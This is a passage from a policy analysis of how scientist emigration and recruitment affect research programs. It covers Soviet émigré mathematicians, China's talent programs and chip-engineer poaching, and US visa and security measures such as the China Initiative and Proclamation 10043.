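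Complete overlap with Soviet research, compared with none, reduced an American mathematician's output by 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers by 2008. The average American mathematician published 6.8 papers in that period, so Borjas and Doran describe the loss as about a third. Complete overlap is an extreme case, since even among the ten most prolific Americans the highest overlap by the same measure was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is complete. Americans who competed with the émigrés also became less likely to write a paper of the highest importance, and the weaker ones more often moved to lesser institutions or stopped publishing. The émigrés' own students did better than others at the same universities, but students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style problems lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

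The émigrés' papers roughly offset the drop in American mathematicians' output, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total had grown much. They attribute this to a fixed number of university posts, limited journal space and the limited attention of other mathematicians. Chemistry had more room for newcomers, because firms could hire them and émigré chemists often entered fields in which American inventors were weak. A recruiter's gain seems to depend on whether it expands its program along with its staff.

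Some of the knowledge that Soviet mathematicians brought with them was shared by their colleagues at home. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a visitor, came from the Soviet Union, where people had done a lot of work on such problems. After the Soviet collapse, American citations of Soviet papers written before 1990 also rose to about 40% above the earlier trend, although translations of many Soviet journals had been available for decades. Scientists who move can tell their new colleagues which of the old papers are worth reading.

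### Turning the estimates into a delay

To use the delay formula, we need a value for s, the share of its effective research labor that a program loses. We can estimate s from the emigration of Soviet mathematicians, because Borjas and Doran recorded what the émigrés had done before they left. Waldinger's results are in standard deviations, which we can't convert to a share without knowing how widely the departments' output varied.

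The 1,051 émigrés were 8.6% of Soviet mathematicians. Multiplying the size of each group by its average output shows that they had written about 15% of the papers from 1978 to 1991. Those papers had received about 30% of the citations in one of the two databases Borjas and Doran used, and 34% in the other. A headcount understates the loss because it gives Andrey Kolmogorov the same weight as a man who published once. Citations probably overstate it, since many of them date from after the émigrés had become well known in the West. The share of papers, 15%, is a reasonable middle value, though it counts a joint paper once for every author.

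If a program has three years to run and λ = 0.5, as before, losing 8.6% of its effective labor would delay it by less than two months and losing 15% by about three, compared with seven months for the 30% loss worked out earlier. If the departing scientists' collaborators supply another 10% of the labor and their output falls by a fifth, as it did in the life sciences, the loss s rises by two percentage points and the delay by about two weeks.

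Three months is a short delay for one of the great scientific migrations of the century, and no recruiter could count on another superpower collapsing to cause one like it. The 336 emigrants who went to the United States had written under 6% of Soviet papers, which corresponds to a delay of about a month. The estimate also assumes that nobody replaces those who leave. In the life sciences, newcomers took about five years to fill the gap completely. Replacement at that pace would help a three-year program only a little and a ten-year program a great deal.

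The damage to students, by contrast, matters more the longer a program has left to run. A program that will finish in three years loses little if its doctoral students are badly taught, since most of them would not have become useful in time, but one that needs another fifteen years will depend on them. A recruiter who takes good teachers early could therefore do much more harm than the formula shows, because the formula leaves out the people the program fails to train.

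### From universities to secret programs

All these studies count papers, patents or citations. Moser and colleagues chose chemistry because chemists patent much of what they invent. They left out the émigré physicists, including several at the core of the Manhattan Project, because their work was often classified and rarely patented. The best study of émigré scientists therefore omits the most consequential group, and nobody has a comparable estimate for a weapons laboratory.

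Recovery probably works differently in secret weapons programs too. Biologists could freely enter the subfield of a star scientist who had died. Outsiders cannot freely join a secret weapons program, may not know that it has a vacancy, and need years to learn the work once they are in. On the other hand, a government can order its best people to fill a gap, which no university can do, and can spend whatever that takes. The evidence does not show whether these obstacles or the government's powers matter more, and the answer may differ between a rich state and a poor one.

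Waldinger's finding that professors' output did not fall when they lost departmental colleagues is probably the hardest to apply to a weapons program. Mathematicians and physicists in the 1930s could do much of their work alone or by letter. Engineers build missiles and reactors in teams, where everyone is in effect a co-author, and Waldinger found that losing co-authors did reduce output. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organized differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or particle physics, where costly equipment draws everyone into a few very large teams. A national weapons program looks more like particle physics.

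Death is also an imperfect stand-in for recruitment. Emigration would do less harm because an emigrant can still answer former colleagues' questions, unless one of the two governments prevents it. But an emigrant can also tell them about good pay and vacancies, and so draw away half a team. The loss depends on age too. The American stars died at a median age of 61, after publishing much of their best work. The chemists who reached the United States were 45 on average when Hitler took power, and a recruiter with a choice would want people younger still.

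## What have China's talent programs achieved?

Since 2008 China has spent heavily on reversing its brain drain, mainly through *talent programs*, state schemes that offer money, posts or status to bring scientists to a country. Most recruits have been Chinese scientists who trained abroad. The aim is exploitation, meaning that China wants to use their skills in its own laboratories and companies. Any slowdown in the country they leave is a side effect. The programs are therefore better evidence on how to recruit scientists than on how much losing them slows a rival.

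### The offers

The best-known program, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 with a target of 2,000 recruits in ten years. Zwetsloot (2020), in *China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition*, puts the actual number at around 7,000. The plan offered signing bonuses, high salaries, research money, and help with housing and children's schooling.

A youth branch, Young Thousand Talents, followed in 2010. According to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023), the program made offers to more than 3,500 researchers, typically under 40, between 2011 and 2017, and required them to move to China full-time. Inside Higher Ed reports that it offered each scientist 500,000 yuan tax-free and a start-up grant of 1 to 3 million yuan. The total was worth $210,000 to $490,000 at 2023 exchange rates, most of it for research. By comparison, the International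 Science and Technology Center in Moscow had spent about $11,000 per participant.

The parent plan had looser terms and often let senior scientists keep their jobs abroad while working in China for part of the year. That suits people who don't want to move, but they can also hide the part-time post from their first employer. A scientist who takes American government money and conceals a Chinese affiliation risks breaking the law. China stopped promoting the plan in 2018, while American officials were investigating scientists over such ties.

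China quietly revived the scheme two years later, according to a Reuters report carried by Taipei Times (2023) and based on more than 500 government documents and three people who knew about the program. The main successor, Qiming ("Enlightenment"), belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Recruits typically get a signing bonus of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and a subsidy for buying a home. Unlike its predecessor, Qiming doesn't publish its recruits' names, and two of the sources said it covers "sensitive" or "classified" fields such as semiconductors.

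Provinces and cities add their own money. Zhejiang province launched its Kunpeng Plan in 2019 to attract 200 technology experts in five years, and had 48 by mid-2022. Wenzhou, a city in Zhejiang, was prepared to invest up to 200 million yuan (roughly $28 million) in each expert. Huzhou, another city in the province, paid employers up to 1.5 million yuan for nominating a successful Qiming candidate. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research body, has its own schemes, such as the 100 Talents Program.

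Some of the recruiting is still public. In March 2025, Beijing Institute of Technology's *BIT opens 2025 program for overseas outstanding young talents* (2025) invited young scholars abroad, including foreigners, to apply for posts in which they would choose their own research. Strider's *The PRC’s 15th Five-Year Plan* describes a proposed "New Thousand Talents Program" in the city of Beijing that would recruit 1,000 leading scientists, mainly from the United States and Europe. Strider is a security company that benefits when the threat looks serious, so its account calls for some caution.

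### Who came and how they did

The best evaluation covers the youth branch, Young Thousand Talents. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang published it in *Science* in 2023, and Stanford's SCCEI describes it in *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*. Shi and colleagues compared the scientists in the first four cohorts, from 2011 to 2013, who accepted an offer with 73 who turned one down.

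The scientists who accepted had strong records, but those who declined had stronger ones. More than half of those who accepted had doctorates from the world's top 100 programs in their fields, and their publications put them in the top 15% of young, research-active scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames. Those who declined ranked in the top 10% and had published 2.93 papers a year, compared with 2.39 for those who accepted. The two groups differed most in the jobs and funding they already had abroad. Among those who declined, 89% held overseas faculty posts, and research grants averaged about $30,000 a year. Among those who accepted, the figures were 14% and about $4,400.

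Shi and colleagues matched each recruit with scientists of similar education and early performance who had stayed in universities abroad. After returning, the recruits published 27% more papers than their matches, and they also published more in high-impact journals. They had 2.4 times as many papers as last author, the position that goes to the head of the laboratory in most sciences. When Shi and colleagues adjusted for differences in funding and team size, the recruits had 1.4 times as many. The gains were largest in chemistry and the life sciences, where research needs expensive equipment and large teams.

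So most of the recruits had been working in someone else's laboratory, and China gave them their own. *China's return incentive scheme lures young scientists*, in the South China Morning Post, reports the researchers' view that the program appealed to people who could run a laboratory but lacked the funds, while top researchers preferred the West, where administrators interfered less. Funding such people is a sensible way to spend money on science. Matching can't remove every difference between those who chose to go and those who chose to stay, but the fall from 2.4 to 1.4 is what one would expect if money and students explained much of the gain.

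The same offer would work badly as a way to slow a rival. It attracts young scientists whose absence their hosts would hardly notice at first, since a laboratory can usually find another postdoctoral researcher, and it leaves the rival's established professors where they are. Some of these recruits would have become leaders in their host country ten or fifteen years later, so losing them might harm a long research program. But the recruits also publish more than they would have abroad, so in a dangerous field an offer like this probably makes the danger arrive sooner.

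### Would they have come anyway?

The *Science* study doesn't show how many of the recruits would have returned without the program. Zwetsloot cites surveys in which many returnees had never heard of the government's talent programs and had returned for personal reasons or a good job. China's living standards had been rising, and its research budgets and private companies had been growing. In the United States, some Chinese professionals felt that employers would not promote them beyond a certain level.

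The Thousand Talents Plan recruited only a small share of the people who returned to China. The Education Ministry counted about 500,000 returning students in 2018 alone, many times the number the plan had recruited in a decade. Most of those students were ordinary graduates whom the plan did not target, so a better test is whether it changed what the most sought-after people did. In 2013 the head of the Communist Party's talent group complained that China still lost more top talent than any other country. About 90% of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates at American universities stayed in the United States, and that rate held steady from 2014 to 2018, when the programs were at full strength. Several prominent AI researchers have returned to China since 2025, though.

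Local figures are just as modest. Zhuji, a small city in Zhejiang, reported more than 200 applicants for talent programs, mainly Qiming, in 2022, but only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had returned. Two of Reuters' sources said that chip experts abroad distrusted China's political environment, and one said they had no idea whether a program might change overnight. Zwetsloot adds that a career in China depends heavily on political connections, which people build by staying there. Some returnees leave again, which is common enough that Chinese has a word for them.

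China's talent programs have had the least success recruiting foreigners. The Thousand Talents Plan's branch for non-Chinese experts enrolled 390 people in its first ten years, and Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* reports that very few non-Chinese researchers used the youth branch. In surveys, typically 10% or fewer of foreign scientists would consider a job in China, compared with more than half for the United States and other Western countries. Hiring a rival's citizens means recruiting foreigners, a harder task that China has not solved with money. The United States would start from a much better position because so many Chinese scientists already want to live there.

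### Does it matter where a scientist lives?

Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024), three analysts at Georgetown University, doubt that scientists' return to China does the United States much harm. Hannas was formerly the CIA's senior expert on open Chinese sources. In *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, they argue that China may gain more from its scientists while they are still abroad. They cite the *Science* study to show that the best scientists are the least likely to return. They add that those who do return may produce less, citing a 2022 study of the youth branch in which recruits' output fell by 30% after the move.

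That is hard to reconcile with the 27% advantage. If the recruits and their matches started with equal output and the recruits' output fell by 30%, the matches' output must have fallen by about 45%, which seems unlikely for young scientists. The two studies probably differ in their samples or in how they count papers. The matched comparison deserves more weight because scientists' output can change for many reasons over their careers, and comparing the same people before and after a move cannot separate those reasons from the effect of the move.

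Their third point is better supported. For decades China has encouraged what it calls "dual bases", subsidizing short visits and urging scholars overseas to serve the country from where they are. Hannas and colleagues describe the career of Gao Huajian, an expert in the mechanics of materials, who spent some 40 years abroad at Stanford, a Max Planck institute in Germany, Brown and elsewhere. While in Germany he was also overseas director of a national laboratory in Shenyang. He trained 35 doctoral students and 37 postdoctoral fellows, of whom more than 20 became leading figures in China, and in recent years he spent over two months of each year there. By the time he formally moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing in January 2024, China had already gained much of what he could offer. Duan Luming, a quantum physicist, held a professorship at Tsinghua from 2011 and advised students there while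 still at the University of Michigan, which he left in 2018.

Gao's career was chosen because it fits the argument, so it can't show how common this pattern is, and Hannas and colleagues themselves call for broader research. Gao's field is also mostly open science, in which a professor can discuss nearly everything with anyone. An engineer at a company with trade secrets, or a physicist in a weapons laboratory, could not openly hold a second post in Beijing. Still, the argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to deny a rival its scientists by giving them visas. An emigrant who keeps supervising students in the home country still contributes to the rival's program. Preventing this would require cutting those ties, which recruits would resent and which would make the offer less attractive.

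### Liang Mong-song

Unlike professors, chip engineers do not publish most of what they learn. Liang Mong-song worked for 17 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and was one of the main people behind its FinFET transistors, which stand up from the surface of the chip instead of lying flat. AppleInsider reported that he left in 2009 after the company passed him over for promotion. He went to Samsung, which then advanced rapidly. The industry labels generations of chips in nanometers, with smaller numbers for denser circuits, and in 2015 Samsung was ahead of TSMC at 14 nanometers.

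A Taiwanese magazine credited Liang with Samsung's rise. ExtremeTech (2015) disagreed, arguing that such an advance takes enormous capital, hundreds of engineers and years of planning, and that no single person could drive it for long. Both may be partly right, since Samsung already had the money, factories and engineers, and someone who had seen a method work could have saved its engineers much trial and error.

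Liang joined SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, as co-chief executive in 2017, at the invitation of its main shareholders, according to Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020). SMIC had relied on Taiwanese expertise since 2000, when its founder staffed it with engineers from TSMC. In December 2020 the board appointed another former TSMC executive above Liang without consulting him, and Liang offered to resign. In his letter, translated in Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had gone through five generations, from 28 to 7 nanometers, in about three years, where an average company would need more than ten. He was defending his own record, and other chipmakers had already developed these generations. Even so, investors valued him, and SMIC's shares fell by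 almost 10% on the news, according to Fortune's *Shares of China’s chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020). Liang withdrew his resignation, and in October 2026 he was still co-chief executive, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網's *梁孟松低調神隱4年*.

A lack of machinery stopped SMIC. Most of the equipment and materials for 7 nanometers came from abroad, and in the same month as the resignation letter the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its trade blacklist. SMIC admitted that this would make it difficult to produce chips of 10 nanometers or smaller. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) still gives 7 nanometers as China's most advanced process, while TSMC, which reached that stage in 2018, now makes 2-nanometer chips. In the delay formula, this is the case where λ is close to 0. A talented engineer sped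 up the work until equipment became the limit, and after that, hiring or losing such a person would not have made much difference to the date.

### The engineers from ASML

The missing machines are for *lithography*, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells it. No Chinese customer has received an EUV machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year (Daily Sabah, *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025). Former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. One veteran was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name with his signing bonus. Inside the laboratory, he recognized old colleagues who were also using aliases.

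The recruiters targeted recently retired Chinese-born engineers, who had years of sensitive experience and few professional reasons to refuse. They also hired Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, whose new team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Some recruits who had become citizens of other countries received Chinese passports and could keep their foreign ones, although China officially forbids dual citizenship. Around 100 recent graduates, each filmed by a separate camera, take apart and reassemble lithography parts and receive a bonus for success, so some of the veterans' skill may already be passing to people who never left China.

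Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the veterans. They said the prototype produced EUV light but no working chips, chiefly because China could not obtain optics as precise as those of the German supplier Zeiss. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

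Making chips on a prototype is a long way from mass production. ASML had its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers didn't produce their first commercial chips with EUV until 2019. Based on that history, Low and colleagues argue that forecasts of commercial-scale Chinese EUV should start from the late 2030s. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) found that China's prototype had still made no chips in August 2026. In October, specialists quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) saw political signaling in China's announcements and doubted that China would have a viable machine within ten years. China is progressing faster on older deep ultraviolet machines. The Straits Times (2026) reported the start of mass production in July, though James puts Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's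 130.

The veterans probably saved China years on the prototype, according to people who had some reason to stress the veterans' importance. But they could not bring Zeiss's mirrors or ASML's 5,100 suppliers with them. Gröttrup's German team could also help the Soviet Union copy a machine they already knew, but they were forced to work, while China pays its recruits.

### Hiring and stealing

Hiring a competitor's engineer is usually legal, and American officials told Reuters that poaching talent is not in itself illegal. Offenses arise from related conduct, such as concealing affiliations, stealing documents or violating export controls. Since October 2022, US rules have also restricted American citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chipmaking in China, which can make the job itself illegal.

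Courts have to separate an engineer's general skill from the former employer's secrets. TIPLO's *TSMC Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) reports that Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang from disclosing TSMC's secrets and from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. By then he had been gone from TSMC for six years. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* describes a clearer case of theft, in which two former TSMC engineers received prison terms of three and two years. The Taiwanese arm of the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron, which had obtained the secrets, had to pay NT$150 million (about $4.6 million).

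Judgments like these work only when a court can reach the defendant or the defendant's money. In 2019 ASML won $845 million against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. The engineer filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continues to operate in Beijing with government support. ASML's employees sign confidentiality agreements, but European privacy law limits how far the company can track them after they leave, and Reuters could not establish whether it had sued anyone over the Shenzhen machine. Much of what the veterans know is also tacit, and it is much harder for a court to stop an engineer from recognizing a mistake a colleague is about to make than from handing over a drawing.

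### How the losing side reacts

South China Morning Post reported that hundreds of Taiwan's chip professionals had moved to the mainland, and Taiwan has treated the best-known of them as traitors. The Dutch government is preparing rules that would require research institutions to screen staff for sensitive work. American policy has gone furthest and has had some effect on recruitment. Two of Reuters' sources said that Chinese scientists, especially those with foreign citizenship or residence, feared losing opportunities abroad or being investigated by the United States if they joined a talent program.

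Recruiters adapted to that fear by offering some of these scientists jobs in Chinese chip companies' overseas offices. "Safer to have one foot in China, one foot out," one source said. These jobs gave China access to the scientists' skills even though pressure from the source country had kept them from moving there.

Recruiters from friendly countries meet resistance too. In November 2025, TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president, over his move to Intel, citing a non-compete agreement and a high likelihood that he had leaked secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025). Taiwan's leading company went to court over a hire by a chipmaker from the United States, Taiwan's main protector. A government that openly recruits from a rival should expect at least as much resistance, since a state can close its borders as well as sue.

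## Have American visa and security rules kept Chinese scientists or driven them away?

Qian Xuesen left China in 1935 to study engineering in the United States, and by the late 1940s he was a leading American rocket expert. He had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and in 1945 he went to Germany with the rank of colonel to question Wernher von Braun. In 1950 the American government withdrew his security clearance, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. When Qian prepared to return to China, officials seized his papers, locked him up for two weeks, and then restricted his movements for five years, partly so that his knowledge of secret work would go out of date.

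The United States let Qian leave in 1955, during talks with China about captured American airmen. A year later he was running China's first missile research academy, and in 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead. Dan Kimball, who was under secretary of the Navy when the case began, called the treatment of Qian the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

Qian could plan a large research program and train people who had never worked in one, but he did not bring China a missile design. China's first ballistic missile, launched in 1960, was a copy of the Soviet R-2, which Soviet advisers had helped Chinese engineers learn to build. Five years of surveillance delayed Qian's return and protected some American secrets, but did not make his skills obsolete. China would have gained less if he had stayed at his university in California for the rest of his career.

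American policy toward Chinese scientists still has two aims that conflict in the same way. Keeping knowledge from China means shutting out people who might learn something in America and take it home, while keeping talent from China means letting people in and making them want to stay. An official handling a visa application has to choose between these aims years before anyone knows whether the applicant will go home.

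### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage that benefited China. Prosecutors used existing laws, and in universities they often charged professors with hiding Chinese jobs or money when they applied for federal grants. Kao and Tadepalli (2025) point out in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* that such charges did not require evidence that any technology had been transferred.

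Prosecutors charged 148 people in all (Yu 2024, *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*). *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues 2022) counts about 150 academic scientists under open investigation and two dozen facing criminal charges. So academics were only about one in six of the people charged, although their cases frightened other scientists the most.

The academic cases went badly for the government. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was arrested in January 2021 over his disclosures to grant agencies. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year later, but by then his laboratory had closed and his research group had scattered. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury failed to reach a verdict. The best-known academic convicted was Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese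 descent. He had lied about his payments from the Thousand Talents Plan, and in 2025 he took a post in Shenzhen.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, ran its own inquiries. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 these had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that 90% of the cases concerned China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs. Lu Wuyuan, a protein chemist, retired from the University of Maryland after an NIH inquiry and moved to Fudan University in Shanghai, though he says his Chinese work never conflicted with his grants.

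The Justice Department dropped the initiative in February 2022. Olsen (2022), the head of its national security division, announced the decision in a speech titled *Countering Nation-State Threats*. He said that real security concerns had driven the cases, but that grouping them under one country's name had fed a belief that the department used a lower standard for people with ties to China. Prosecutors would now weigh whether a researcher had meant to deceive and whether the case involved national security. Grassley (2022), the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected within days that 80% of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. Some members of Congress called for the initiative's return in July 2025.

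### Proclamation 10043

Trump's *Proclamation 10043* took effect on June 1, 2020, with no end date. It bars Chinese citizens from getting student (F) or exchange (J) visas for graduate study or research if they have ever studied at, worked for, or taken money from an organization that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. It exempts undergraduates, permanent residents, spouses of Americans, and people in fields that would not help that policy. The text does not list the organizations or fields.

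Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021), in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, tried to estimate how many students the restriction would affect. They assumed that officials would apply it to all science and engineering fields, and to graduates of eleven universities that had ties to the defense industry or were on an American export blacklist. In 2019 about 2,850 graduates of those universities had gone straight to further study in the United States. After allowing for people who went later and for other grounds of refusal, they suggested, with little confidence, that there would be 3,000 to 5,000 refusals a year, or 16% to 27% of new Chinese graduate students in science and engineering.

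Officials refused 1,964 visas under the proclamation in the fiscal year ending September 2021, when the pandemic was still limiting travel. Later statistics don't include this figure. The rule also affects students partway through a degree. The PIE News reported that a fifth-year doctoral student working on AI in transportation could not get a visa to return after visiting her family in China.

The effect on the two aims depends mostly on how many such students would have settled in America. McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong report in *In the race to attract the world's smartest minds, China is gaining* that more than 83% of the Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates from 2017 to 2019 still lived in the country in 2023. Zwetsloot and colleagues found that 546 of the Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in 2017 had first degrees from the eleven universities.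 If they stayed at the same rate, about 450 remained and about 90 left. Shutting out a group like that each year would prevent about 90 people with American doctorates from leaving for China or another country, but the United States would lose about 450 who would have stayed.

That is a poor trade unless the 90 are much more dangerous than the 450 are useful. They might be, since some graduates of these universities go on to work for the Chinese military or its suppliers, and graduates of these universities may also go home more often than other Chinese students. Nobody outside the government has published a separate stay rate for them. Scientists who remain can pass on knowledge too, as Gao Huajian did during decades abroad. A rule based on the laboratory and project a student is joining would identify risky cases better than one based mainly on where the student took a first degree, but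 it would need many more officials who understand the science.

China's Education Ministry figures on returnees mostly reflect ordinary graduates rather than people with American doctorates, so they don't necessarily contradict the high stay rate. These figures include the ministry's count of returnees for 2018 and the 82.5% "return rate" for 2019 that Kwan cites in *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration*.

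### Americans in Chinese chip plants

The Commerce Department had long controlled exports of equipment and software. In October 2022 it also began requiring "US persons" to have a license before they helped develop or produce advanced chips at plants in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, and anyone physically in the United States. The rule applied to logic chips with modern transistors at 16 or 14 nanometers and below, and to the more advanced kinds of memory.

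Toolmakers withdrew their American staff from affected plants within days, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China until it had studied the rule. Chinese chip companies had also relied on American executives. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 senior executives with American citizenship at 16 listed companies, most of whom had worked in Silicon Valley before moving to China.

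The October 2022 rule barring American citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a license is the only American measure aimed directly at taking skilled people out of a rival's program while it was running. It offered them nothing in return for leaving. Engineers had to choose between their jobs and their American citizenship, and some chose their jobs. Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC, had returned to Chinese nationality by 2025. The rule also gives ambitious Chinese chip engineers a reason not to take American residence, since that would limit where they could work later. The rule's effect on Chinese production can't be separated from that of the equipment controls issued on the same day, which probably mattered more.

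### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In late May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or in "critical fields" (WBHM, *Rubio says U.S. will 'aggressively' revoke visas for many Chinese students*). Neither category had a definition. The Niskanen Center calculated in *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work* that a list of 18 critical technologies could cover nearly all of science and engineering, and so more than 100,000 students. Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, did not object to excluding people with military or intelligence connections but called the wider plan "not rational" (WUTC, 2025).

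Two weeks later Trump said Chinese students were welcome as part of a trade truce. In August he said 600,000 could come and that it was "very insulting" to tell them otherwise. The Washington Times (2025) reported harsh reactions from national security analysts. Fewer than 280,000 Chinese students were in the country, and officials later explained that the 600,000 covered two years of visas.

In September the president imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, initially for twelve months. The fee is not aimed at China, whose citizens receive about one in eight H-1B approvals, while Indians receive about seven in ten. The immigration service then clarified that the fee does not apply to people already in the United States on student visas who change status there, so a Chinese graduate of an American university can still take a job without it. A laboratory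 hiring a researcher directly from Beijing has to pay, which makes the H-1B an expensive way to recruit a rival's scientists. Kwan expects startups, universities and research institutes to find the fee hardest to afford.

Applications never recovered from this or from the longer decline before it. The Institute of International Education counted about 373,000 Chinese students in America in the 2019–20 academic year, 277,000 in 2023–24 and 266,000 in 2024–25. The Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026) reports that Chinese applicants received 46% fewer student visas from May through August 2025 than in the same months of 2017. The count comes from the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors lower immigration. Because the comparison starts in 2017, the drop reflects the pandemic and several years of falling demand as well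 as the policies of 2025. The State Department had also stopped scheduling student visa interviews worldwide for about three weeks in spring 2025, during the busiest part of the season.

Proclamation 10043 has outlasted all these announcements, under presidents of both parties, and it may now affect more people. In June 2026 the Pentagon published a list of 188 "Chinese military companies" that includes the technology firms Alibaba and Baidu. Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* (2026), written by an immigration lawyer, warns that former employees of listed companies could now be refused visas for graduate study in America, even though some of these companies have little or no military business. This could make it harder for a Baidu engineer to leave for an American doctorate. Alibaba has sued to get off the list.

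### The case for the rules

Some Chinese espionage in the United States has come through universities. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation by inviting him to lecture at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, one of the eleven universities on the list above. Xu wanted the company's methods for making jet engine fans from composite materials. Belgian police arrested him in 2018, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He had also handled Ji Chaoqun, who came to Chicago on a student visa in 2013, later enlisted in the US Army, and went to prison for acting as a Chinese agent.

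Kao and Tadepalli studied the effects of such theft by following the American firms targeted in 164 known cases of economic espionage. China was the beneficiary in 80% of the cases. When the spies succeeded, a firm's revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years. When they failed, neither changed, which is good evidence that the theft itself did the damage. American exports in the affected industries fell by 60% over a decade, but this figure is harder to trust because spies probably choose industries in which foreign competitors are already catching up. China's exports in those industries did not rise, so the stolen secrets hurt the victims more than they helped the thieves.

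Their two examples show who tends to be involved. Janice Capener ran operations at a Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, and passed its pricing plans to a local competitor. David Lee, a technical director at the paint company Valspar, copied its trade secrets before leaving for a job in Shanghai with a Japanese rival, and was arrested before he could deliver them. Both were trusted employees of private companies, so neither Proclamation 10043 nor an investigation of university grant forms would have caught them.

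Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that the initiative had turned up very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China early. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) argues for a much tougher response to Chinese spying but still calls the movement of talent legitimate and even beneficial. Lohn (2026), a security analyst at Georgetown University, makes a similar combination of recommendations in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission. He asks for stricter cyber defenses at AI companies and better policing of chip smuggling, along with more visas and a warmer welcome for foreign researchers. In Lohn's view, keeping such people has drained talent from their home countries. The disagreement is narrower than the politics suggest, since hardly anyone defends admitting intelligence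 officers. The argument is about how many other people the government should turn away or frighten to stop one.

### How many have left

Xie and colleagues searched a database of scientific papers for people with Chinese surnames who first published from an American address and later from a foreign one. According to SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, which summarizes the published version of the study, 19,955 such scientists left the United States between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. Departures increased by 75% after the China Initiative began.

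The initiative can explain only part of the 75%, though newspapers often quote the whole figure as its effect. The researchers' charts show departures climbing steadily for years before 2018, as Chinese universities grew richer. If the 75% is the rise from 2018 to 2021, about 1,500 people left in 2018, and departures had been growing by between 6% and 7% a year until then. At that pace, about 1,800 would have left in 2021. The initiative could explain at most the other 800 or so who left that year, and the pandemic, anti-Asian violence and better Chinese offers must account for some of them.

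Eight hundred extra departures a year is a small part of the Chinese-born scientific workforce in America, though the loss depends on who leaves. McCarthy and colleagues counted at least 85 rising or established scientists who moved full-time from the United States to Chinese institutions between the start of 2024 and the autumn of 2025, more than half of them in 2025. Some of these moves were in preparation before Trump returned to office. People gave reasons such as aging parents and a wish to teach in China, and one mathematician, Zhang Yitang, cited worsening relations between the two countries. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) cites press reports that engineers are leaving American companies for well-paid jobs in China. Its writer, an engineering professor, also reports getting far fewer inquiries from students overseas.

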